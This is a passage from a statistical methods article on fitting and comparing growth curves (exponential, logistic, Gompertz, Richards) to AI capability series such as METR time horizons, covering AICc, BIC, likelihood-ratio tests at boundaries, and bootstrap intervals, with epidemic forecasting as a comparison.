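The clearest improvement comes from knowing the early growth rate. If the analyst can fix the slope of the line instead of refitting it, the chance of detecting the bend at half the ceiling rises from 12% to 50% at the higher noise level, and from 28% to 93% at the lower. For AI, though, the series itself is the only obvious evidence of how fast ability would grow if nothing slowed it.

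Knowing that the curve is symmetric can also help locate the ceiling. If the process slows down in the mirror image of how it sped up, a series that has passed its inflection point determines the rest of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason to expect this symmetry.

If the ceiling were known, only the timing would need to be estimated. One published rule holds that forecasts become reliable once a series has passed a third of its ceiling, but the ceiling estimates in the work that proposed it were far too low. Such a rule could be trusted only if independent evidence fixes the ceiling, as a country's population limits the number of people a disease can infect. On a benchmark, only the instrument ceiling can be known this way.

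Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. Modis fits the curve several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. This may offset the tendency of early fits to underestimate the ceiling, but in METR's series it would give the most weight to the most recent measurements, which are the least precise.

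Sandberg and colleagues add that the estimate should instead count as an upper bound if the brake acts strongly from low levels. But a logistic fit can underestimate the ceiling in that case. The Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 800 minutes brakes early, and a logistic through its values at years 0, 1 and 2 has a ceiling of only about 74 minutes. A late brake causes overestimates because the first part of the curve is almost perfectly exponential. Treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound therefore requires assuming that the brake does not act late.

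No method can detect a ceiling unless the test can measure capabilities close enough to it. METR's measurements were reliable only up to 16 hours, which is 80% of a hypothetical 20-hour ceiling but 40% of a 40-hour one. Any points that could have revealed a 40-hour ceiling would have been beyond the test's reliable range.

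## Comparing curves with information criteria

A logistic always fits at least as well as an exponential. On the ten invented measurements, the sum of squared log residuals is 0.1011 for the logistic and 0.1175 for the exponential. Information criteria make the comparison fairer by adding a penalty for each parameter.

### What AIC, AICc and BIC estimate

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in 1973. Its formula is

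AIC = −2 ln L + 2k,

where L is the highest likelihood the curve can reach on the data and k is the number of parameters estimated. Lower scores are better. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain that AIC estimates how much information is lost when a model stands in for reality. In practice, that means how badly the fitted curve would predict a fresh set of measurements from the same process. The likelihood alone is too optimistic about this, because the same data were used to choose the parameters. Akaike found that in large samples ln L is too high by about k.

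AIC estimates how well a curve would fit new measurements taken at the same dates as the old ones, so it does not estimate how well the curve will predict next year's. Two curves that agree over three years of data but diverge in the fourth year can have the same score.

If the errors are independent, normal and of equal size, the likelihood depends only on the sum of squared residuals S and the number of points n. Leaving out constants that are the same for every curve,

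AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k.

The penalty of 2k is too small for a short series. Suppose a curve has p parameters and the true error variance is σ². The fit estimates the variance as s² = S/n, which is usually too low. On the same scale, the average score for predicting n fresh values is n ln s² + (n + p)σ²/s². The average of σ²/s² is n/(n − p − 2), a step that *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) traces to Sugiura's work in 1978. The score on the original data is n ln s² + n, so the average gap between the two is

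n(n + p)/(n − p − 2) − n = 2(p + 1)n/(n − p − 2).

Writing k for p + 1 turns this into 2kn/(n − k − 1), or

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

The derivation of AICc is exact for straight-line models and approximate for a logistic. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 points per parameter. For a logistic with four estimated parameters, that threshold is about 160 frontier points, so AICc is the right choice for any capability series.

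The Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n, instead approximates how probable each candidate is given the data, if all were equally probable beforehand. As the data grow without limit, the candidate with the lowest BIC will be the simplest of those closest to the truth. With fewer than eight points, ln n is below 2, so BIC penalises each parameter less than AIC does, despite its reputation for favouring simple models. When an exponential is compared with a logistic, AICc penalises the logistic's extra parameter more than BIC does for series of up to 21 points.

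| Score for the ten invented points | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| n ln(S/n) | −44.4 | −45.9 |
| AIC | −38.4 | −37.9 |
| AICc | −34.4 | −29.9 |
| BIC | −37.5 | −36.7 |

The exponential scores best on all three criteria, by half a point on AIC and 4.5 points on AICc, but it is the wrong model because the measurements came from a curve with a ceiling of 800 minutes.

### Counting parameters and points

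Analysts usually estimate the error variance from the residuals, so it counts as a parameter. An exponential has k = 3 (starting level, growth rate and error variance), a logistic or Gompertz has 4, and a Richards curve with ν free has 5. A parameter that the analyst set before seeing the data does not count, but one chosen by trying several values and keeping the best does, even if the program treated it as fixed.

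Leaving the variance out of the parameter count doesn't affect a comparison by plain AIC, because counting it adds 2 to every score. It does affect a comparison by AICc, because the correction grows faster than k. With ten data points and the variance counted, the full penalties are 10 for the exponential, 16 for the logistic and 25 for the Richards curve. Without the variance they would be about 5.7, 10 and 16, so the Richards curve's penalty would exceed the exponential's by about 10 instead of 15.

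The correction is undefined when n = k + 1 because its denominator is zero, which happens for a Richards curve with six points. With five points the correction is −60, a large reward for using too many parameters, and a program that does not check for this will rank the Richards curve best. A logistic still has a valid score with six points, but the correction alone adds 40.

Expanding a series into daily values inflates the differences in AIC between curves. Cutting the sum of squares by 5% lowers AIC by 0.9 points with 18 ECI records, but by 65 points with 1,270 daily values made from those records, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

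If the measurement errors are known, there is no need to estimate the variance. *Information Criteria for Deciding between Normal Regression Models* (2013) gives the score for that case as S/σ² + 2k, where k counts only the curve's parameters, and no small-sample correction is needed. For time horizons, σ is not really known, because METR's published intervals do not measure the scatter around a trend.

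### How much better a saturating curve must fit

For a given number of points, the penalties determine how much smaller a curve's sum of squares, S, must be than the exponential's for the curve to be preferred. At ten points, the logistic's AICc penalty is 6 higher than the exponential's, so the logistic is preferred only if its n ln(S/n) is lower by more than 6. This requires its sum of squares to be below exp(−6/10), or 55%, of the exponential's.

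| Points | Logistic, AICc | Richards, AICc | Logistic, BIC | Logistic, plain AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 97% | 23% | 22% |
| 10 | 45% | 78% | 21% | 18% |
| 15 | 22% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 15% | 29% | 14% | 10% |

In the invented series, the logistic's sum of squares was 14% lower than the exponential's, and a reduction that small is not unusual. For the ten-point series from the power calculation, which ends at half its ceiling, the reduction would typically be around 19% with errors of about a factor of two in either direction, and much of it would come from fitting noise. With errors of a factor of 1.5, the typical reduction is around 29%. Both are well short of the required 45%.

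So a lower AICc for the exponential at small n shows only that the third curve parameter did not improve the fit enough to offset its penalty. It is not evidence that there is no ceiling. At ten points, the 45% threshold happens to be almost the same as that of the two-sided 5% test in the power calculation, and that test usually missed the bend in a series that had reached half its ceiling.

Plain AIC would make a ceiling easier to find, but it would also produce too many false ones. With ten data points, it would select a bent curve for about a quarter of truly exponential series. Half of those curves would bend downward, so about one exponential series in eight would appear to have a ceiling.

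### Krakauer's benchmark curves

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a four-parameter logistic, a four-parameter Gompertz and a straight line to the record scores on each of five benchmarks, and chose between them by plain AIC. The paper is mainly about whether a single general factor explains AI scores, and the curves describe how the record scores rose. Krakauer chose the logistic for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with a ceiling of 94%, and for GPQA Diamond, with a ceiling of 92%. The Gompertz was chosen for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with an impossible ceiling of 104%, which Krakauer interprets as no saturation yet. The straight line was chosen for two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K.

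These fits use only seven to ten points each. With the variance, each sigmoid has k = 5 and the line has k = 3. On GPQA Diamond, with eight points, the correction is

- for the logistic, 2·5·6/(8 − 5 − 1) = 30, which raises its score from 16.7 to 46.7;
- for the line, 2·3·4/(8 − 3 − 1) = 6, which raises its score from 29.6 to 35.6.

The line now scores 11.1 points better than the sigmoid, whereas before it scored 12.9 points worse. The table below shows the same calculation for all five benchmarks, using whichever sigmoid scored better on each.

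| Benchmark | Points | Sigmoid, AIC | Line, AIC | Sigmoid, AICc | Line, AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 85.9 | 35.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 46.7 | 35.6 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 36.0 | 63.5 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 59.3 | 47.5 |

All three sigmoids that Krakauer chose lose to the straight line. (Krakauer does not say whether the published scores count the variance. If they don't, every AICc in the table rises by 2 and the gaps stay the same.)

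The result for GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the clearest bend, reverses if the variance is not counted as a parameter. In that case k is 4 for the logistic and 2 for the line, the corrections are 13.3 and 2.4, and the logistic wins with a score of 30.0 against 32.0. The line still wins on MMLU and HumanEval. Most software handles the parameter count without showing it to the user.

That bend is probably real. The published scores imply that the logistic's residual sum of squares was 88% lower than the line's, and an ordinary F-test on those two sums would give a p-value of roughly 1.5%. But with eight points, AICc selects the logistic only if the reduction is at least 97%. On MMLU and HumanEval the reductions were about 52% and 47%, so the evidence for a bend was weak even without AICc's penalty.

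The line ranks above the logistic because seven to ten points are too few to estimate a floor, a ceiling, a slope and a date all at once. This doesn't mean that scores will keep rising in a straight line, since they would soon pass 100%. For a percentage, it is better to fix the floor at the guessing rate and the ceiling at the highest attainable score. The logistic then has k = 3, the same as the line, so the curve with the smaller sum of squares ranks higher. On GPQA Diamond that could well be the logistic, though its ceiling would then be an assumption.

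### Akaike weights

Only differences between scores mean anything, so analysts usually subtract the lowest score from the rest and call the result Δ. Burnham and Anderson suggest that a model with Δ up to 2 has substantial support, one between 4 and 7 considerably less, and one above 10 essentially none. They also convert the differences into Akaike weights:

w = exp(−Δ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the candidates).

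The weights add up to 1, and the ratio of two weights measures how strongly the data favour one curve over the other. A Δ of 2 corresponds to a ratio of 2.7, a Δ of 4 to 7.4 and a Δ of 10 to 148. On plain AIC, the ratio for Krakauer's MMLU logistic against the line is only 1.7.

Here are the weights for the four curves on the short candidate list, fitted to the logs of the ten invented measurements.

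| Curve | k | Sum of squares | Δ (AICc) | Weight | Forecast for year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 0.118 | 0 | 76% | 2,700 min |
| Gompertz | 4 | 0.100 | 4.4 | 8% | 1,600 min |
| y′ = r·y^p | 4 | 0.100 | 4.4 | 8% | 1,600 min |
| Logistic | 4 | 0.101 | 4.5 | 8% | 620 min |

The true value in year 5 is 670 minutes. The three bent curves fit almost equally well, and the one with by far the best forecast has a slightly lower weight than the other two. Averaging the forecasts by weight, which Burnham and Anderson recommend when no model is clearly best, gives about 2,400 minutes. Reporting this average is more honest than reporting one curve's forecast, but averaging cannot recover information that the data points do not contain.

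The weights depend on which curves are compared. With only the exponential and the logistic, the exponential's weight would be 90%. Adding up the weights of the saturating curves doesn't give the probability that a ceiling exists, either. The Gompertz counts as a saturating curve, but its fitted ceiling here is several hundred years of human work, which in practice is no ceiling. A curve that fits badly can also get a weight of 99% if the others are worse.

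Burnham and Anderson (2002) are firm that a near-tie is not a defect of the criterion. It means the data are inadequate for choosing. They also object to calling the winner "significantly" better, because a criterion ranks models and has no fixed error rate. (When AICc compares a logistic with an exponential, the rate is about 2% at eight points, 5% at ten and 9% at fifteen.)

More detailed data do not always show which curve fits best. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends to results on individual tasks, rather than to one horizon per model, and scored them by a form of cross-validation. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, or 3 when older models were included. The analyst treats this as a tie, though it looks less close on AIC's scale, where the gaps are twice as large. The forecasts still differed widely. The 50% horizon reaches one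 month around September 2028 with steady exponential growth and around November 2027 with an accelerating trend, but it almost never reaches one month with a saturating trend.

### Scores on raw and log data

An analyst who fits one curve to minutes and another to log minutes cannot compare their AIC scores directly, because the score for the raw fit depends on the unit of time. The exponential has an AIC of −38.4 when fitted to the logs of the ten measurements and 44.9 when fitted to the minutes themselves, where its sum of squares is about 488. The log fit therefore appears better by 83 points. Converting the measurements to hours changes only the unit, but it lowers the raw score to −37.0 and leaves the log score the same, which shrinks the gap to 1.4.

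The two likelihoods are densities on different scales. Burnham and Anderson write out the log-normal density, which has an extra factor of 1/y compared with a normal density for ln y. Including this factor adds 2 Σ ln y to the AIC of any model fitted to logs. For this series the correction is 67.9, which raises the log model's AIC to 29.5. That is 15.4 points lower than the AIC of the model fitted to the raw values, and the gap is the same whatever unit y is measured in. This comparison is sound, and it supports multiplicative errors for this series.

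Any other change of variable needs its own correction. *Choosing the observational likelihood in state-space stock assessment models* (2016), a fisheries paper, adjusts the log-likelihood in the same way to compare models of fish numbers with models of the proportions at each age. In the dispute over METR's data, the AIC of a sigmoid fitted to raw horizons would need the correction before it could be compared with the AIC of a line fitted to their logs. Scores from different sets of points can't be compared at all, even if the sets differ only by one AI model that an analyst excluded as an outlier.

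### The argument for hyperbolic growth

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also uses AIC to argue that growth is faster than exponential. It proposes a different measure, the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR paid to attempt the same tasks. Success rates for both the model and the humans fall as tasks get longer, and the measure is the length at which the two curves cross. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but it was more reliable than the human baseline on tasks up to about 4.5 hours long.

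If success on the log-odds scale is α + β ln t for a task of length t, the curves cross at

ln t = (α_model − α_human) / (β_human − β_model).

The human and model slopes β are both negative, and the models' slopes have been moving towards the human one. When the slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. The post therefore proposes a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and compares it with an exponential using AIC with the small-sample correction.

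| Measure | Weight of exponential | Weight of hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human-relative horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The curves tie on METR's own measure. On the human-relative measure, the ratio of 99 to 1 corresponds to a Δ of about 9. The next result appeared to confirm this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 444 billion minutes, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

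The author raises the main objection, which is that the comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which METR had to use substitutes or fill in missing results, and that the weights are quite sensitive to which points are included. The author considers the theoretical argument stronger than the statistical one. A commenter on the post disputes the theory too, saying that the slopes show no consistent trend from model to model. The author replies that a regression does find a trend among OpenAI's models, though the trend across all companies was not statistically significant until Opus 4.5 was released.

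The least-squares form of AIC also assumes errors of similar size, but errors in this measure grow rapidly as the model and human slopes converge. The reported slopes are −0.40 for Opus 4.5 and −0.38 for humans. If the gap were 0.03 instead of 0.02 and nothing else changed, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to about 58 million. The human slope is also doubtful, because METR thinks its baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If we assume that people would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

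The hyperbola may well describe this measure better than an exponential does, but largely because of how the measure is built. Passing a fixed human baseline at every task length is a real milestone, but it does not require infinite ability. The weights are also not evidence against a ceiling on METR's usual measure, because neither candidate curve had one.

### Why an infinite ceiling upsets the usual test

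Nested curves can also be compared with the likelihood-ratio test, which is older than information criteria. Its statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, which for least squares is n ln(S_exponential/S_logistic). For the invented series, the statistic is 1.50. Under the usual theory, if growth were exponential, the statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, and a value at least this high would occur 22% of the time.

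That theory requires the tested hypothesis to lie inside the range of possible parameter values. An infinite ceiling means c = 1/K = 0, which is at the edge of the range if the program does not allow negative c. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews this case. In a truly exponential series, noise produces an upward bend about half the time. The fitted c is then exactly zero, the logistic coincides with the exponential, and the test statistic is zero. The correct distribution of the statistic is therefore an equal mixture of zero and the usual chi-squared, a result that goes back to Herman Chernoff in 1954. With this distribution, the p-value halves to 11%, and the 5% threshold falls from 3.84 to 2.71.

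In this case the standard table makes a ceiling harder to detect than it should be, but *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) warns that standard critical values can instead produce too many false positives in some boundary problems. AIC is also affected because its penalty rests on similar theory. When c cannot be negative, the extra parameter can fit noise in only one direction, so in large samples a penalty of about 1 would be more appropriate than 2.

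Allowing negative c, which is sensible for other reasons, moves zero from the edge of the allowed range to its interior and restores the usual distribution for a logistic, but not for a Richards curve. When the ceiling is infinite, a Richards curve is an exponential whatever the value of ν, so ν cannot be estimated under the hypothesis being tested. The program still searches over ν and keeps the best-fitting value, which makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a bend.

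*Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues, 2026) gives the large-sample theory for problems with both features, such as locating a disease gene on a chromosome. At each position the statistic follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, and the test uses the highest value along the whole chromosome. In the curve comparison, ν takes the place of the position, so the threshold has to be higher than for any single ν, by an amount that depends on the range searched.

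With ten points, no large-sample result is very reliable. It is safer to simulate several thousand series from the fitted exponential, with the same dates and error size, fit both curves to each, and count how often the statistic exceeds the observed one. Brazzale and Mameli mention a case, a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown variances, in which the statistic grows without bound as the sample size increases, so it has no limiting distribution. Even there, simulating at the actual sample size gives a usable answer.

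## Bootstrap intervals for ceilings, inflection dates and forecasts

To bootstrap, an analyst creates many artificial versions of a data set, refits the curve to each, and uses the spread of the refitted values to measure uncertainty. The method needs no formula for a standard error and works the same way for a ceiling, an inflection date or a forecast. The result depends heavily on how the analyst creates the artificial versions, and with ten data points every way of creating them has serious weaknesses.

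### Resampling the points

The simplest recipe treats the frontier points as a random sample:

1. Draw ten points from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the curve and record c = 1/K, the inflection date and any forecasts.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% percentile interval.

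Resampling the points with replacement captures the scatter of models around the trend without assuming anything about its size or shape. It works well for large samples, but with only ten points, each has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being absent from a resample. A resample contains 6.5 distinct points on average, and 11% of resamples omit both of the last two points.

Those absences matter because some points are much more informative than others. In the series of ten invented measurements, the last one supplies 47% of the information about c when the starting level and growth rate are also fitted. Without it, the logistic's ceiling is halved, and without the last two, the fit has no ceiling. The spread of refitted ceilings therefore mostly reflects how often the resamples include the last one or two measurements.

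The bootstrap is less reliable for shorter series. With seven points, 44% of resamples contain four or fewer distinct points, so a four-parameter sigmoid has at least as many parameters as distinct points to fit. The curve can often pass through all of these points exactly, and when it does, its ceiling means very little.

### Resampling residuals, or simulating from the curve

Two other bootstrap methods keep all the dates, so every resample includes a point at the last date. To resample residuals, the analyst fits the curve, draws ten residuals with replacement from the ten observed ones, adds them to the fitted values and refits. On a log scale, this assumes that a residual from 2023 could equally well have occurred in 2026, which is doubtful for METR's series because its newest points have the largest errors.

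The alternative, a parametric bootstrap, draws new errors from an assumed distribution. *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, a study of mpox forecasts, gives a typical recipe:

1. Fit the curve and calculate S, the sum of squared residuals.
2. Estimate the error variance as S/(n − p), where n is the number of points and p the number of curve parameters.
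3. At each date, draw a value from a normal distribution centred on the fitted curve.
4. Refit the curve to the simulated series.
5. Repeat 300 times.

With 300 refits, only seven or eight lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, so it is better to run several thousand, which takes very little computing time for a short series. The analyst can also widen the errors for recent models or correlate them between models, if they know by how much.

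Dividing by n − p matters because the curve is fitted to the same data used to calculate the residuals, which makes them smaller than the true errors. Raw residuals have the same problem, and multiplying them by √(n/(n − p)) corrects it. Even with these corrections, percentile intervals are too narrow for a short series. Hesterberg (2014) warns in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that in small samples they contain the true value far less often than they should. The next table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value if the errors were normal and the curve were linear in its parameters.

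| Points | Curve parameters | Coverage, variance S/n | Coverage, variance S/(n − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 71% | 86% |
| 10 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 15 | 3 | 89% | 93% |

With ten points and three parameters, widening the interval for c by about a fifth on each side restores 95% coverage in this idealised case. A logistic curve is not linear in its parameters, so coverage could be even lower.

### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

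METR resamples the test results behind each horizon. METR describes three levels, which for its suite of 228 tasks in 79 families work like this:

1. Draw 79 task families with replacement.
2. Within each chosen family, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each chosen task, draw from the model's attempts, of which there are usually eight.
4. Recalculate the task weights, refit the success curve and record the horizon.

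Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals much too narrow, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. The procedure resamples families first because tasks in the same family also resemble each other.

A strong model's upper limit depends on the few long tasks it fails. If those tasks belonged to three families, about 5% of resamples would contain none of them, and almost nothing in those resamples would bound the horizon from above.

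Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples and refitted the line through the log horizons for each one, which gave their range of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. An interval for the slope requires scoring every model on the same resampled tasks. Drawing tasks separately for each model, as METR does for its published error bars, would treat the error that all models share as independent and overstate the uncertainty in the slope.

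The recipes therefore measure different things:

| Recipe | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling points | Scatter of models around the trend | Errors common to all models, doubt about the curve |
| Resampling residuals | The same scatter, with the dates fixed | Errors common to all models, changes in error size, doubt about the curve |
| Simulating from the curve | Errors of the assumed size and shape | Anything missing from the error model, doubt about the curve |
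| Families, tasks and attempts | Choice of tasks, luck in individual attempts | Scatter between releases, errors in human times, doubt about the success curve and the trend |

The omissions in the last row can be large. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's logistic success curve with a more flexible one. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. More resampling could not have revealed this difference, because every refit used the same logistic formula.

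Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, fits a flexible curve using isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises with task length. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for this method even in large samples, so Gulyas draws only n^(2/3) observations in each resample. With 228 tasks that would be 37, which may be workable. With ten frontier points it would be about five, too few to fit a three-parameter trend.

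To get a fuller interval for a trend, the analyst can resample the tasks, recalculate all the horizons, add the extra scatter between releases and refit the trend. This extra scatter should exclude measurement error, because resampling the tasks already accounts for it.

### Failed fits, pile-ups and skew

The estimate of c for the ten invented measurements is 0.00137, with a standard error of about 0.0012. Refits to simulated series should be roughly normally distributed around that estimate, which implies the following ceilings.

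| Share of refits | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 25% | below 460 min |
| 50% | below 730 min |
| 75% | below 1,700 min |
| 88% | finite |
| 12% | none |

Even the middle half of the distribution spans almost a factor of four. A mean would be useless, and a standard deviation just as arbitrary, because both depend on the limit the program sets for K. If K is limited to 100,000 minutes, all the refits without a ceiling end up at the limit, and the mean ceiling is about 14,000 minutes. Raising the limit to a million increases the mean to about 120,000 but leaves the median at 730.

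Discarding the refits at the bound is no better. The remaining 88% give a 95% interval from about 270 to 8,000 minutes, but the upper limit is finite only because every refit without a finite ceiling was discarded, so the interval is not evidence that such a ceiling exists. The full set of refits gives a lower limit of about 270 minutes and no upper limit.

The analyst should sort the refits by c and then convert to K. Sorting by K puts a refit with c = −0.0005 (K = −2,000) below every refit with a finite ceiling, even though it shows less sign of saturation than any of them.

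The 12% measures roughly how often noise alone could account for a bend this large, not the probability that growth has no ceiling. It is close to the 11% p-value from a one-sided test for a downward bend in the same series, which measures much the same thing.

Simpson and Maclaren (2024), in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, explain why a finite interval is suspect when data barely constrain a parameter. A valid confidence interval must usually be able to extend without limit in this situation, but an estimate plus or minus two standard errors is always finite. They note that a naive bootstrap typically fails here too. In one of their examples, with 11 points from a logistic model with an added death rate, the likelihood-based interval for K runs from 74 to 200, but 200 is just the edge of the range they searched. Such an upper limit is informative only if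 there is an independent reason to rule out higher values, as there is for a percentage score.

Some refits produce no usable estimate. When METR added noise to its task lengths and fitted a flexible local average to the results, some of the curves for Claude Opus 4.6 never crossed 50% and so gave no horizon. METR left the model's entry blank. Dropping only the failed refits would have been misleading, because a success curve that stays above 50% probably comes from a resample in which the model did unusually well.

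### Inflection dates and forecasts

Inflection dates are usually easier to estimate than ceilings. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that, in a standard epidemic model, the data determined the timing of the peak better than the outbreak's final size. A logistic's inflection date is easier to estimate because it depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. At a fixed growth rate, a ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection by only 3.3 doubling times.

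The next table refits the invented series with several fixed ceilings, all of which are compatible with the data at the 95% level.

| Ceiling (min) | Inflection (years after first point) | Level in year 4 (min) | Level in year 5 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 | 250 | 290 |
| 730 | 3.8 | 420 | 620 |
| 2,000 | 4.7 | 590 | 1,200 |
| none | never | 750 | 2,700 |

The measurements end in year 3 and are consistent with an inflection that has just happened, one that is more than a year and a half away, or none at all. An average date would leave out the possibility of no inflection, so it is better to report the share of refits in which the inflection has passed, lies ahead, or never comes.

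The forecasts for year 4 differ by a factor of three, and those for year 5 by a factor of nine. An analyst can see this spread by recording the forecast from every bootstrap refit. Plugging the average parameters into the logistic would not show it, because the logistic is far from linear in its parameters.

In about 6% of the simulated series, the refitted curve became infinite before year 5. Hyperbolic curves are especially prone to this, since a small change in the last few points can shift that date by years or remove it. Percentiles can still be computed when some forecasts are infinite, but the interval may then have no upper limit.

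All these figures describe the underlying level. An interval for the next measurement must also include that measurement's own error.

### What the symmetry of the logistic contributes

Once a series has clearly passed its inflection point, bootstrapping a logistic fit can give a narrow interval for the ceiling K. Much of that precision comes from assuming a logistic curve, which fixes K at exactly twice the level at the inflection point.

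Suppose the estimated inflection level is 100 minutes, give or take 10%. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its inflection level, so the ceiling would be 180 to 220 minutes. On a Richards curve with ν from 0.1 to 4, the ceiling could be between 1.5 and 2.6 times the inflection level, which widens the range to 135–285 minutes. Only data from well beyond the inflection can narrow that range.

Before the inflection, the choice of ν matters even more. In the invented series, the best-fitting ceiling is about 270 minutes with ν = 4 and 730 minutes with ν = 1, and it rises to several hundred years as ν approaches zero. These fits are almost equally good, with sums of squares of 0.112, 0.101 and 0.100. Fixing ν at 4 also lowers the 95% lower limit for the ceiling from 290 minutes to about 165, which is below the highest measurement, though that measurement may be too high.

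Letting ν vary in every refit accounts for more of the uncertainty than fixing it at 1, but the interval can still be too narrow. A parametric bootstrap simulates every series from the best-fitting curve, including that curve's value of ν. If that value is badly wrong and the simulated errors are small, the refits will cluster around the wrong shape. Bootstrapping separately with ν fixed at 0.25, 1 and 4 avoids relying on a single estimate of ν and shows how much the results depend on the curve's shape.

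### Including doubt about the curve

An interval calculated within one family of curves assumes that the family is right. For the invented series, AICc prefers the exponential, and a parametric bootstrap of the exponential gives a 95% interval of roughly 2,000 to 3,600 minutes for year 5, when the true level is 670 minutes. The interval is narrow because ten points are enough to estimate the exponential's two parameters well, and because every refitted curve is also an exponential, which cannot level off.

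Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their forecast of when AI systems will reach a one-month horizon. Their 80% interval spans about two years. It leaves out possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which they say are the source of most of their uncertainty.

Repeating the choice of curve inside the bootstrap brings in some of the missing doubt:

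1. Fit all the candidate curves and calculate their Akaike weights.
2. Choose one curve at random, with probability equal to its weight, and simulate a series from it.
3. Fit all the candidates to the simulated series and select the one with the lowest AICc.
4. Record which curve won and what it forecasts.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Drawing the generating curve afresh each time is important because, if every series came from the exponential, the bootstrap would mostly confirm the original choice. Resampling the points would avoid choosing a generating curve, but AICc would treat a point drawn three times as three independent measurements and so favour complicated curves.

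Model selection by AICc is unstable here. When the series are simulated from the fitted logistic and the exponential is the only alternative, AICc selects the logistic in about one series in six. It does so mainly when noise has exaggerated the bend, and the estimated ceiling is then typically below 400 minutes. The selected forecasts therefore tend to form two clusters, with the exponential forecasts too high and the logistic forecasts too low.

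For the forecast, it may be better to sample from all the candidate curves than to select one. The analyst repeatedly draws a curve with probability proportional to its weight, then draws one forecast from that curve's bootstrap. With the four candidates and weights from the AICc comparison, this gives an interval of roughly 450 to 3,800 minutes for year 5. The interval contains the true level and is wide enough to discourage planning around its midpoint. It still reflects only those four curves, and different weights would change it.

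### Coverage in epidemic forecasting

Epidemiologists have used bootstrapped Richards curves for years, and epidemics end soon enough to check the results. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) presented software for this in *GrowthPredict* and applied it to the 2022 mpox outbreak in the United States. They fitted a Richards curve and a generalised logistic, y′ = r·y^p·(1 − y/K), to weekly new cases, then simulated 300 series with normal errors from each fit.

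| Curve | Weeks of data | 95% interval for final outbreak size |
|---|---|---|
| Richards | 10 | 8,300–11,000 |
| Generalised logistic | 10 | 120,000–170,000 |
| Generalised logistic | 12 | 20,000–29,000 |
| Either | 32 | 28,000–30,000 |

After ten weeks, one curve's estimate of the eventual total was too low by a factor of about three, and the other's was too high by a factor of about five. Neither bootstrap interval came close to the actual total, and the two intervals were far apart. Two more weeks of data moved the generalised logistic's estimate far more than its bootstrap allowed for.

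The Richards curve's shape parameter, ν, was also estimated from the data. Its 95% interval was 1.2 to 2.1 after ten weeks, compared with 0.32 to 0.40 for the complete outbreak. The curve that fitted better also forecast worse. The Richards curve's average error over the first ten weeks was 12 cases a week, against 19 for the generalised logistic, but over the next four weeks it was 1,960, against 1,240. The Richards curve's 95% prediction intervals contained none of those four weekly counts, and the generalised logistic's contained one.

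That result comes from a single outbreak, and intervals often do better. *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic* tested four-week forecasts in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2019. While cases were rising, prediction intervals from the Richards curve contained 81% of later counts, and those from the logistic curve contained 69%. When case numbers then oscillated, coverage fell to 55% for the Richards curve and 38% for the logistic. A sum of two logistic curves reached 100% coverage in the rising phase, mainly because its intervals were very wide.

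Coverage of 55% to 81% is well short of 95%, even though these forecasts extended only four weeks ahead. A capability forecast for two or three years ahead extrapolates much further relative to the length of its series, so there is little reason to expect better coverage. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) warn in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that common modelling practices can also greatly exaggerate confidence, so that large errors go unnoticed.

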